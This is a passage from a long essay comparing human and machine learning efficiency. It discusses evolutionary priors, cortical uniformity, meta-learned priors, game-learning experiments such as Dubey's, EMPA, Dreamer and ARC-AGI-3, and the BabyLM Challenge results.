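Midler and Vazquez provide a proof of concept on toy problems. They tested how fast the networks learned the same task they had evolved for, so the experiment does not show that evolution can prepare a learner for something new. Their "genome" was also the full table of weights, which a large brain cannot inherit. The eLife editors call the evidence incomplete and find it unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. The evolutionary explanation of human learning needs a compact genome that speeds up the learning of unfamiliar things, and neither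 experiment has yet produced one.

### How uniform the cortex is

Byrnes thinks the cortex is nearly uniform and starts from random settings. If he is right, evolution supplied the learning algorithm and nearly everything else comes from experience, so he would not expect inherited content to explain most of the brain's learning efficiency. He counts about 100 million repeating units in the cortex. A short description can specify a huge structure by repeating units in this way, so the genome's small size fits his view well.

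Anatomy gives some support to the idea that cortical areas share a common template. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) argues that they must, because the six-layered structure is so similar across areas and species, and that each area modifies the template. Zador also notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex.

Better evidence comes from cortex that receives unusual input. In blind people, areas that would normally process vision help process language. In animal experiments, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which then processed visual stimuli. Evolution therefore cannot have equipped that area only for sound.

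*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the rewiring. The experiments involved only the areas that first receive signals from the senses, which may well share a method of recognizing patterns that frontal areas do not use. The researchers also relied on chemical cues that guide growing nerve fibres, and visual and auditory areas share some of these cues. In the decade that followed, nobody seems to have published a successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

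Cortical areas also differ measurably. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) lists differences in layer thickness, cell density and the proportions of cell types. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds that patterns of gene activity vary between regions. It treats the repeating circuit as a useful simplification but not a complete theory of the cortex, because learning takes place inside structures that already constrain it.

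These differences are only weak evidence against Byrnes's claim, because he says only that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform. The same algorithm could run with different settings in different areas, much as a transformer's layers can vary in width. Evidence that areas learn by different rules would count against him, but differences in thickness or cell density do not establish that. Even if the wiring is uniform, though, the starting weights need not be random. The rewired auditory cortex shows that early sensory areas are flexible, but they could still start with a general prior that suits both sight and sound. The evidence makes it unlikely that the cortex inherits detailed knowledge, but it could inherit a modest general prior.

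### Inherited rewards

Inherited goals would take up even less of the genome. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, suggested in an interview with Patel that evolution's main discovery may have been reward functions, the built-in signals that steer a learning brain toward some things and away from others. Hunger and pain are obvious examples, but curiosity, surprise and responses to other people may matter more for learning. Patel has similarly suggested that evolution found the right loss functions.

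Such signals could save data by leading a child to informative experiences and by providing feedback long before any final success or failure. AI researchers have used the first approach. Agent57, a DeepMind program, exceeded a standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, partly because it was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

It is less clear how rewards could explain the gap in language. A language model need not explore to find informative text, because its developers have already collected it, and every token it predicts gives it feedback. A child's interest in faces and voices probably helps the child learn more from each sentence, but nobody has shown that it makes thousands of words unnecessary. The subtler rewards would also be hard to specify in a genome. A genome can encode a detector for something that looks roughly like a face, but it cannot refer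 directly to concepts the brain has yet to learn, such as a friend's approval.

Byrnes has written a lot about innate rewards, mainly because they could determine the goals of a brain-like AI. But he attributes most of the brain's advantage to its learning algorithm. If Marblestone is right instead, the missing ingredient would be an objective, which is architecture only in the broad sense.

### Installing priors in ordinary networks

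Engineers can test how much a prior helps by giving one to an ordinary network. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used language-like patterns called formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

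McCoy and Griffiths took the prior they wanted from a Bayesian model, a program that starts with a probability for every possible rule and revises the probabilities as it processes examples. Their model favoured rules with short descriptions. They drew thousands of languages from it and used them to train an LSTM by meta-learning, a procedure that improves a network's ability to learn. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original's weights so that the next copy would learn better, and the end result was a set of starting weights.

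They then tested the network on 56 languages that were new to it. A standard LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score, while the LSTM with the new starting weights nearly matched the Bayesian model. Both LSTMs had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, so the starting weights alone accounted for nearly all of the tenfold difference in data.

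The gain almost vanished on English, so a prior for tidy artificial languages apparently helps little there. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The standard network had a perplexity of 19.75, and the network with the prior had 19.67. With half the text, the scores were 23.4 and 22.7. A rough interpolation between these figures suggests that the prior helped as much as about 14 percent more text would have when the networks had half the text, and one or two percent more when they had all of it. The prior helped more in some smaller networks with little data, and with sentences that repeat a structure several times, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

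*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method does not install a prior. In a Bayesian model, the prior keeps penalizing complicated rules however long learning goes on, whereas this method affects only where learning begins. In the settings the critics examined, McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the networks began to memorize their examples and did worse on new strings, to some degree in all 56 languages.

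They also object to the original score, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. In one of the languages, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After seeing 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the meta-trained network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 A's. For longer strings it predicted the end too early, and training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the rule and was right at any length. The network did generalize beyond its examples, but it did not grasp the rule as people do when they count.

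In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025), Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz offer another interpretation, that meta-learning gives the network useful circuits, such as counters, which ordinary training has trouble finding from random weights. On this account, it matters more that the practice languages require such circuits than that their rules are simple. This would fit the evolutionary explanation, since a genome could more easily encode the wiring of a counter than a preference over all possible languages.

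*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary next-token prediction to give transformers a general prior. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. The grids had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and each sequence of grids followed a different update rule, set by a small network with random weights. The model could not have memorized the answers, so to predict the next grid it had to work out the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers discarded sequences that were too easy to compress, because they were too predictable for the model to learn much from.

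The models trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Models that skipped the grids needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity, even counting the grid tokens. The models that started with grids also finished with perplexity 4 to 6 percent lower. Starting with grids even beat starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. Scores on reasoning tests rose only a little. On grade-school mathematics problems, the success rate with 32 attempts allowed rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

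Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that resetting those layers to random values before the text training hurt the models more than resetting any other part. Grid training had also produced many more attention units that find an earlier match for the current token, a step that in-context learning relies on. For web text, resetting the feedforward layers improved results, because those layers had stored details specific to the grids. This fits Karpathy's guess that a model's general circuits can be separated from its knowledge.

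The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens, far short of a leading model's size and data. The advantage grew between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, so it may hold up at larger scale. But the best data-efficiency multiplier so far is 1.6, while the gap in language is a factor of at least several thousand.

The experiment is still informative about genomes because the program that generates the grids is tiny, even though the trained weights would be much too large to inherit. A genome could in principle work the same way, by having the developing brain produce patterns and learn from them before birth. The 775-megabyte limit therefore applies to the instructions for building the brain's starting state, not to the starting state itself.

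### A compact prior is also a design

There would still be better designs to find even if, as critics often argue, people need so little data because they inherit a prior from evolution. In that case, a description of at most 775 megabytes, together with one childhood of experience, would be enough to produce a person. Engineers do not have that description. If they did, they could put it into every machine they built, and the machines would need far less data. So if the critics are right, the undiscovered gain is in the starting state or the rewards rather than in the learning algorithm.

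Much of what a genome can hold is architecture even in the narrow sense. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognizing images, have a prior built entirely into their wiring. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. Zador argues strongly that innate structure is important, and concludes from this that more powerful architectures modelled on the cortex may still be undiscovered.

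The critics can reply that a short description may be very hard to find. A genome of 6.2 billion bits is one of 2^(6.2 billion) possible sequences, and evolution searched among them for hundreds of millions of years, using countless quadrillions of animals by Zador's estimate. If engineers had to repeat a search of that size, the brain's example would be of little practical use. In a toy experiment by Midler and Vazquez, the search trained 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations, with 100 passes per network. It took about 40 million passes in total and saved a learner about 1,450, so about 28,000 learners would have to use the result before it saved as many passes as the search took.

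Engineers, however, have more efficient ways to search. Natural selection uses little information from each animal beyond its number of surviving offspring, while gradient descent computes how every weight should change. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for their "genome" for this reason. Researchers can also borrow directly from the brain, as they did when they took the idea for convolutional networks from the visual cortex. Much of what evolution found, such as a rat's fear of the smell of foxes, is useless to an AI system, so nobody would have to find it again.

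Engineers can probably skip more of evolution's search for some parts of the inheritance than for others. A reward for novelty is easy to write down, and researchers have already rediscovered it. The finer social drives may have taken evolution a very long time to find, and could be correspondingly hard to copy. Lee and colleagues found a useful general prior with a simple generator and modest computing power, so at least some priors are easy to find. But nobody has yet given a language model a prior that reduces the data it needs by anything close to the factor of a thousand or more that separates it from a child.

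## People and programs learning unfamiliar games

Video games allow a fairer comparison between people and programs than language or driving. Researchers can give both the same new game and count the minutes or moves each needs. They can also change the game's graphics so that everyday knowledge no longer applies, while keeping the rules and the shortest route to the goal the same. This gives a rough measure of how much of people's speed comes from what they already know, whether they inherited it or learned it in childhood.

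### Hiding what people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids dangers to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played the same game with textures that disguised the objects, and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning program that started with no knowledge of the world took about 4 million inputs for either version.

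The researchers then built a larger game for people only, because it was too hard for the programs of the time. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without touching an enemy or spikes. A new group of 120 people played each version, and most versions hid or changed one kind of cue.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
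| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of a danger | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
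| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these object cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped, but two more general assumptions helped more: that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. With every object cue hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the layout. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably makes people look better than they were, because it leaves out those who quit.

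To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues repainted the small game in similar ways and ran the learning program on each version. Hiding the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many inputs. The researchers attributed this to the prior built into its convolutional network.

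Even in the hardest version, people knew that things fall and that the left key moves the character left, and they could assume that the game had a goal. The researchers made one more version for themselves, which hid the object cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times and still found this one extremely hard to finish.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the object cues helped people. In the small game, people needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the program. With every object cue hidden in the large game, they took 20 minutes, or 60,000 inputs at the same rate of about 3,000 a minute. The program needed 4 million inputs for an easier game, so people were still at least 60 times more efficient. Their remaining advantage could come from the priors they kept or from a better way of learning, and the experiment cannot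 separate the two. The program's design also dates from 2017, and later designs need much less play.

The most useful priors appear early in life. By two months, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, and by three to five months they group things by similarity. They don't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. This order is consistent with the earliest priors being innate, but infants could also have learned from two months of looking around.

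Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building the priors into a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program, EMPA, the kind of assumptions that people have. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, some of which may move by themselves or chase others. It also assumes that events such as pushing, destroying and picking up happen when objects touch, and that a player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left. It learns the rules of each particular game by playing.

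EMPA does this by comparing possible rulebooks, using Bayes' rule:

*p*(*θ* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *θ*, *a*) × *p*(*θ*)

*θ* is a rulebook, *s* is everything EMPA has observed in the game and *a* is the list of its own actions. A rulebook scores well if it was initially plausible and predicts what happened. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks. EMPA uses the best rulebook it has found so far as a simulator and searches in it for a winning sequence of moves. If it has never observed two kinds of object touching, it also plans moves to bring them together and observe the result.

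The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 simple games, with twenty people per game. They drew all objects as plain coloured blocks and shuffled the colours between players. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number of steps taken. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games, and ahead of them on about two thirds. Double DQN, a well-known deep learning program for Atari games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA and the median person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve the first two, and had not solved the others after a million.

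Some critics of the argument from the brain see EMPA as evidence that people learn quickly because of their priors, since a well-known inference method matched people once it had suitable assumptions. Others reply that EMPA is irrelevant to deep learning because it is not a neural network. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it considers only rulebooks written in the same language as the games. Tsividis and colleagues accept that it might do worse in worlds that fit its assumptions less well.

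The first group is right that ordinary inference with strong priors is enough to learn simple games at human speed. But EMPA differs from Double DQN in its input, learning method and planning as well as its priors, so the experiment does not show how much the priors alone contributed. EMPA also needed more than its knowledge of objects. With that knowledge unchanged, it failed at many games when the researchers replaced its exploration with mostly random moves, and it also failed more often when they removed parts of its planning method. People could call the habit of testing contacts with unknown effects a prior or a part of the algorithm, but in EMPA someone had to design it.

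Tsividis and colleagues suggested that deep networks might acquire similar priors without programmers writing them by hand, for instance through meta-learning.

### Practising in imagination

A program can also learn from little play by building a world model and practising in it. EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with no built-in knowledge of objects or goals. One of its networks compresses the screen into a summary. A second uses this summary and a possible action to predict the next summary and the reward. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward will follow from a situation.

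Before each move, the program samples several actions, simulates their consequences, and spends most of its remaining simulations on the actions that look best. After taking the action that comes out best, it adjusts the second network to match what actually happened and the third to suggest the actions the search rated best. It also re-evaluates stored moments from earlier play with its latest networks, so it can learn many times from the same second of real play.

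The usual test of such programs allows 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. But it scored below the human in 11 games. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in the games' own points.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
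|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 |

EfficientZero V2 does best in games where quick reactions bring frequent points, and worst in some games that require a lot of exploration or a long series of correct moves before any reward. In Freeway, the player scores nothing until a chicken crosses a busy road. Several other programs in the comparison scored more than 20, so EfficientZero V2 may never have got the chicken across by chance and so had nothing to learn from. A person can guess from the picture that the chicken should cross. Private Eye, in which a detective searches a city for stolen goods, is also much easier for someone who knows what detectives do. We therefore can't tell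 from the scores alone whether the program lacks knowledge or a good method of exploring.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a longer test. A player has to gather wood, make better and better tools, mine iron and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3, the program described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds without human examples or a graded series of lessons. Every copy the researchers trained succeeded within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second.

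Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its successor, Dreamer 4, entirely on 2,541 hours of people's recorded play. A transformer first learned to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognize when they had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practised inside its own simulation. Each run began from a recorded moment, and training made actions that led to better results more likely. The program did not play the real game until the test.

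Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of its hour-long test games and an iron one in 29 percent, but it found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. An earlier program from OpenAI, trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got past making sticks. World models evidently need much less data, and much of that data is easy to collect because it can be video with no record of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still learned most of how actions affect the game.

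Dreamer 4 still falls far short of people. It can take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, which makes it hard to remember where a cave was. It also followed a fixed list of items to get on the way to the diamond, rather than planning the sequence itself. Its low success rate therefore understates how far it was from planning like a person.

Byrnes's argument that AlphaZero's games against itself should be counted also applies to these programs. EfficientZero V2 uses 32 simulated steps for each decision in its robot control tasks. At that rate, its two hours of Atari would involve about 60 hours of imagined play, not counting any re-evaluation of old moments. Byrnes adds that for people, imagined practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it, because someone playing chess in their head notices little of their surroundings. Some of his readers suggest that the brain runs simulations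 unconsciously and much faster than real time, but he finds this implausible.

The answer to Byrnes is that only real experience is scarce. A robot can break or a car can crash while gathering it, whereas a simulation needs only computation. Engineers who lack data can reasonably ignore the simulated steps. But anyone asking whether the brain has a better learning algorithm should count them, because a learner that needs 60 hours of simulation for two hours of play may be using more computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

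### Puzzles that need little knowledge

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well people and programs learn something new when acquired knowledge is of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful agents that people have from early childhood. In the 2024 study *H-ARC*, people on average solved 76 percent of the training puzzles and 64 percent of the harder public evaluation set.

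The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of a hidden set of puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, a method that briefly trains a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. People take about five minutes per puzzle on a second set, ARC-AGI-2, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in December 2026.

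Some of the early difficulty came from how programs took in the puzzles. A language model usually reads a grid as a string of digits, in which two vertically adjacent cells can be far apart. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) instead treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another. An ordinary image-processing transformer, trained this way only on ARC puzzles, solved about 60 percent of the original evaluation set, close to the human average. People see the grids as pictures from the start, so even on these puzzles they have an advantage that doesn't come from how they reason. Very small recurrent networks have also done well on the puzzles, which is more directly relevant to architecture.

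High scores on these puzzles do not prove that a model learned from a few examples alone. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. In the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated digits into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

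The foundation's newest test, released in March 2026, consists of small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and sees what changes. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. At least two people have beaten each game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says people and models received the same information.

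The test counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. In effect, the scoring reflects the view that only real experience is scarce. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a middling first-time player used by the number the model used. It then squares this ratio, according to The Decoder's *ARC AGI 3 offers 2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent.

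Every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objected that the scoring method guarantees people a score of 100 percent, since the baseline is the median among those who solved the game, and that it heavily penalizes anyone slower. That is a fair criticism of the launch figures, which made models look worse than a simple count of solved levels would have. To get full marks, a model also has to beat successful players, not average ones.

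In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the two models, both from spring 2026, often understood what a single action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, much as Dubey's players assumed that the princess was the goal. Sometimes they solved a level without learning how the game worked, and could not build on their success.

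Part of the trouble was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning from move to move and condense it when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning in this way. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) reports that it used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with the same kind of software.

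In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the higher score to the surrounding software. But as ARC Prize describes it, this software only lets the model reuse its own earlier work, and people remember what they were thinking a minute ago without any help. The lower score was also far above any model's score in the spring.

Astra also needed less experience when it thought longer. With the standard software, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. It finished the games in fewer moves, which cut the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to $26,000.

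ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan ahead. This resembles what EMPA does, except that nobody gave Astra a language for describing games. This finding largely answers the objection that EMPA has no bearing on deep learning, because a trained neural network can evidently form and use the same kind of model of a game. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many generated games, which would have made the test more familiar than it looks. Even so, that practice would have worked as a prior, and the people in the comparison had also played games before.

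These results suggest that a new architecture would improve game learning less than the older comparisons implied. Programs that start from nothing still have trouble with exploration and long-range planning, as their scores in Private Eye and Minecraft show. A pretrained model handles both in ARC's games, although those games are short and predictable and have no time pressure. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed, which takes much longer to play, but players have written many guides to that game. Priors seem to explain most of the difference in how quickly people and programs learn a new game, but not how a person acquires such priors in one childhood when a model needs trillions of tokens.

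## Models trained on a child's worth of language

A person picks up general knowledge of language and the world in one childhood. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest held every year since 2023, researchers test whether a language model can do the same by training it on no more words than a child hears.

### The contest and its tests

Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, based the larger limit on the number of words a child hears by age twelve, with some rounding up, and the smaller one on the number heard in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a collection made largely of film subtitles, conversations, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Speech to children rose from 5 percent of it in 2023 to about 29 percent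 in 2025. Entrants may now use other text within the word limit.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the faulty one. GLUE, a group of comprehension tasks, tests skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models get some extra training on each GLUE task before the test. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of what is in which box, and whether people read more slowly when they reach words to which the model gives a low probability.

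One of the 2023 tests measures how a model generalizes. The model learns to sort sentences from labels that fit two rules equally well, for example a superficial rule, "contains the word *the*", and a grammatical one, "contains an adjective". New sentences then show which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

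At first, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that scores rose with the amount of computation, which favoured well-funded teams. Children also do not hear every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025 the organisers have therefore limited training to 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the others, counting repeats, which usually allows ten passes through the text. They have not limited the amount of computation.

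### What won

The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was based on LTG-BERT, a transformer with several recent refinements, and also let each layer draw on all the earlier layers. Like other BERT-type models, it learned by masked prediction, which means guessing hidden words from the text on both sides. It trained on 100 million words and scored 0.74 overall. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and about 15,000 times as much training text, scored 0.71.

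That lead comes from the test of generalization, where ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Llama 2 did better on GLUE, 0.84 to 0.78, even though it was only given a prompt while ELC-BERT had extra training on each task. On BLiMP they were nearly equal, with ELC-BERT at 0.85 and Llama 2 at 0.84. A model can therefore learn most common English grammar from a child's quantity of text, so the huge gap in data between people and commercial models tells us little about how efficiently models can learn it.

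The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combines masked prediction with the usual next-token prediction. It shifts its predictions of hidden words by one position so that the same network can do both tasks. It scored 0.81 on BLiMP with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Two thirds of its training text came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so the text was less like what a child hears than its quantity suggests.

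The table shows the new entry with the highest average score on the language tests in each 2025 track, as reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Most of the baselines were earlier winners that the organisers retrained under the new limit.

| Track | Best new entry | Score | Best baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Masked prediction that concentrates on the words the model finds hard | 58.3 | GPT-BERT | 57.3 |
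| 100 million words | Diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden | 58.4 | GPT-BERT | 63.0 |
| Images and text | BitMar | 49.0 | Flamingo | 55.8 |
| Learning with a teacher model | Student that writes endings to stories and learns from the teacher's marks | 54.4 | Student that learns from a teacher's corrections | 54.1 |

So no entry beat the baselines in the 100-million-word and image-text tracks, and the winners of the other tracks beat them by a point or less. A separate prize went to the most humanlike model, judged by how closely it matched people on reading times, the endings given to invented words and the order in which vocabulary is learned. In the small track, the winner was a mixture of experts, which divides the work among several smaller networks. It scored 31.5, against 19.8 for the best baseline.

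Many teams tried a curriculum, usually starting with easy text and moving to harder text. Warstadt and colleagues found this largely unsuccessful in 2023. It was again the most popular idea in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the training objective or the architecture worked best. Cleaner text and better-chosen settings also helped.

In 2025, GPT-BERT scored 57.3 when trained on 10 million words, while an ordinary GPT-2 model scored 55.4 when trained on 100 million. By this rough comparison, GPT-2 would have needed more than ten times as much text to match GPT-BERT. Only a small part of this advantage comes from masked prediction, since a version of GPT-BERT that spent 94 percent of its training on next-token prediction still scored 56.1 with 10 million words.

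This comparison doesn't show that the rest of the gain came from architecture, though. The organisers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline, and its highest learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 140 times lower than GPT-BERT's. The two models also differed in size and in how many words they processed per step. The tenfold gain could be much smaller if the baseline were better tuned.

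*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round in February. The round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and dropped the separate tracks for models trained with images or with a teacher. Few teams had entered those tracks, no image-text model had beaten the baselines, and no model with a teacher had done better than those trained on text alone.

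Entries in the small track in 2026 show that architectural changes bring uneven gains. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes two models with a redesigned attention layer. They ranked 53rd and 60th of 127 overall, less than a point above the GPT-2 baseline, but the better one scored 72.3 on BLiMP against the baseline's 65.2. An additional training objective accounted for 1.9 points of that gain. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports a BLiMP score of 71.2 for a model that runs the same few layers repeatedly. It had a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, but its overall score was two points lower.

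### What the small models still lack

Contest models cannot reliably learn a new task from a prompt. The organisers wanted to test comprehension that way in 2023, but their baselines often did no better than guessing, and they had the same problem in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues cite a likely reason from an earlier study, in which the match-finding attention units that in-context learning relies on formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model in the 100-million-word track is trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, counting repeats. Young children can learn from instructions after hearing less language than that. The shortfall may be fixable without a new architecture, because Lee and colleagues produced more of these units by training on patterns from cellular automata.

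The models are also poor at everyday knowledge and conversation. In the test of everyday knowledge, a model has to pick the plausible scenario from two, so guessing scores 50 percent. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* came out, the best score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5 percent. Charpentier and colleagues single out a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

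The small models do best at grammar, but Bazin and colleagues find gaps there too. On BLiMP, individual adults agree with the expected answers a little under 90 percent of the time, and their majority vote does so 96 percent of the time. GPT-BERT comes close to the individual score. But BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, while linguists who believe in innate grammar emphasize rare ones that children master after hearing few examples. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can" and leave the earlier "is" in place. GPT-2 models hardly did better than chance at forming questions, whatever text they were trained on, and 50 million words gave no better results than 10 million.

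More text of the same kind is therefore unlikely to solve this problem, at least within the amount of language a child hears. That is consistent with children having an innate grammatical prior, but also with their having a better general learning method. Bazin and colleagues don't favor either explanation. They conclude only that the contest has not shown that a learner can acquire syntax without built-in knowledge of language. The worst results also come from plain GPT-2 models and older networks, not from the contest's winners.

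They also tested whether training on speech instead of written text helps. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of recorded family conversation scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, while some other comparisons favored speech and others favored written text. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children either have different learning biases from the models or use information that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking. This is a reasonable guess, but researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters for their learning. Children of the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

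### One family's speech

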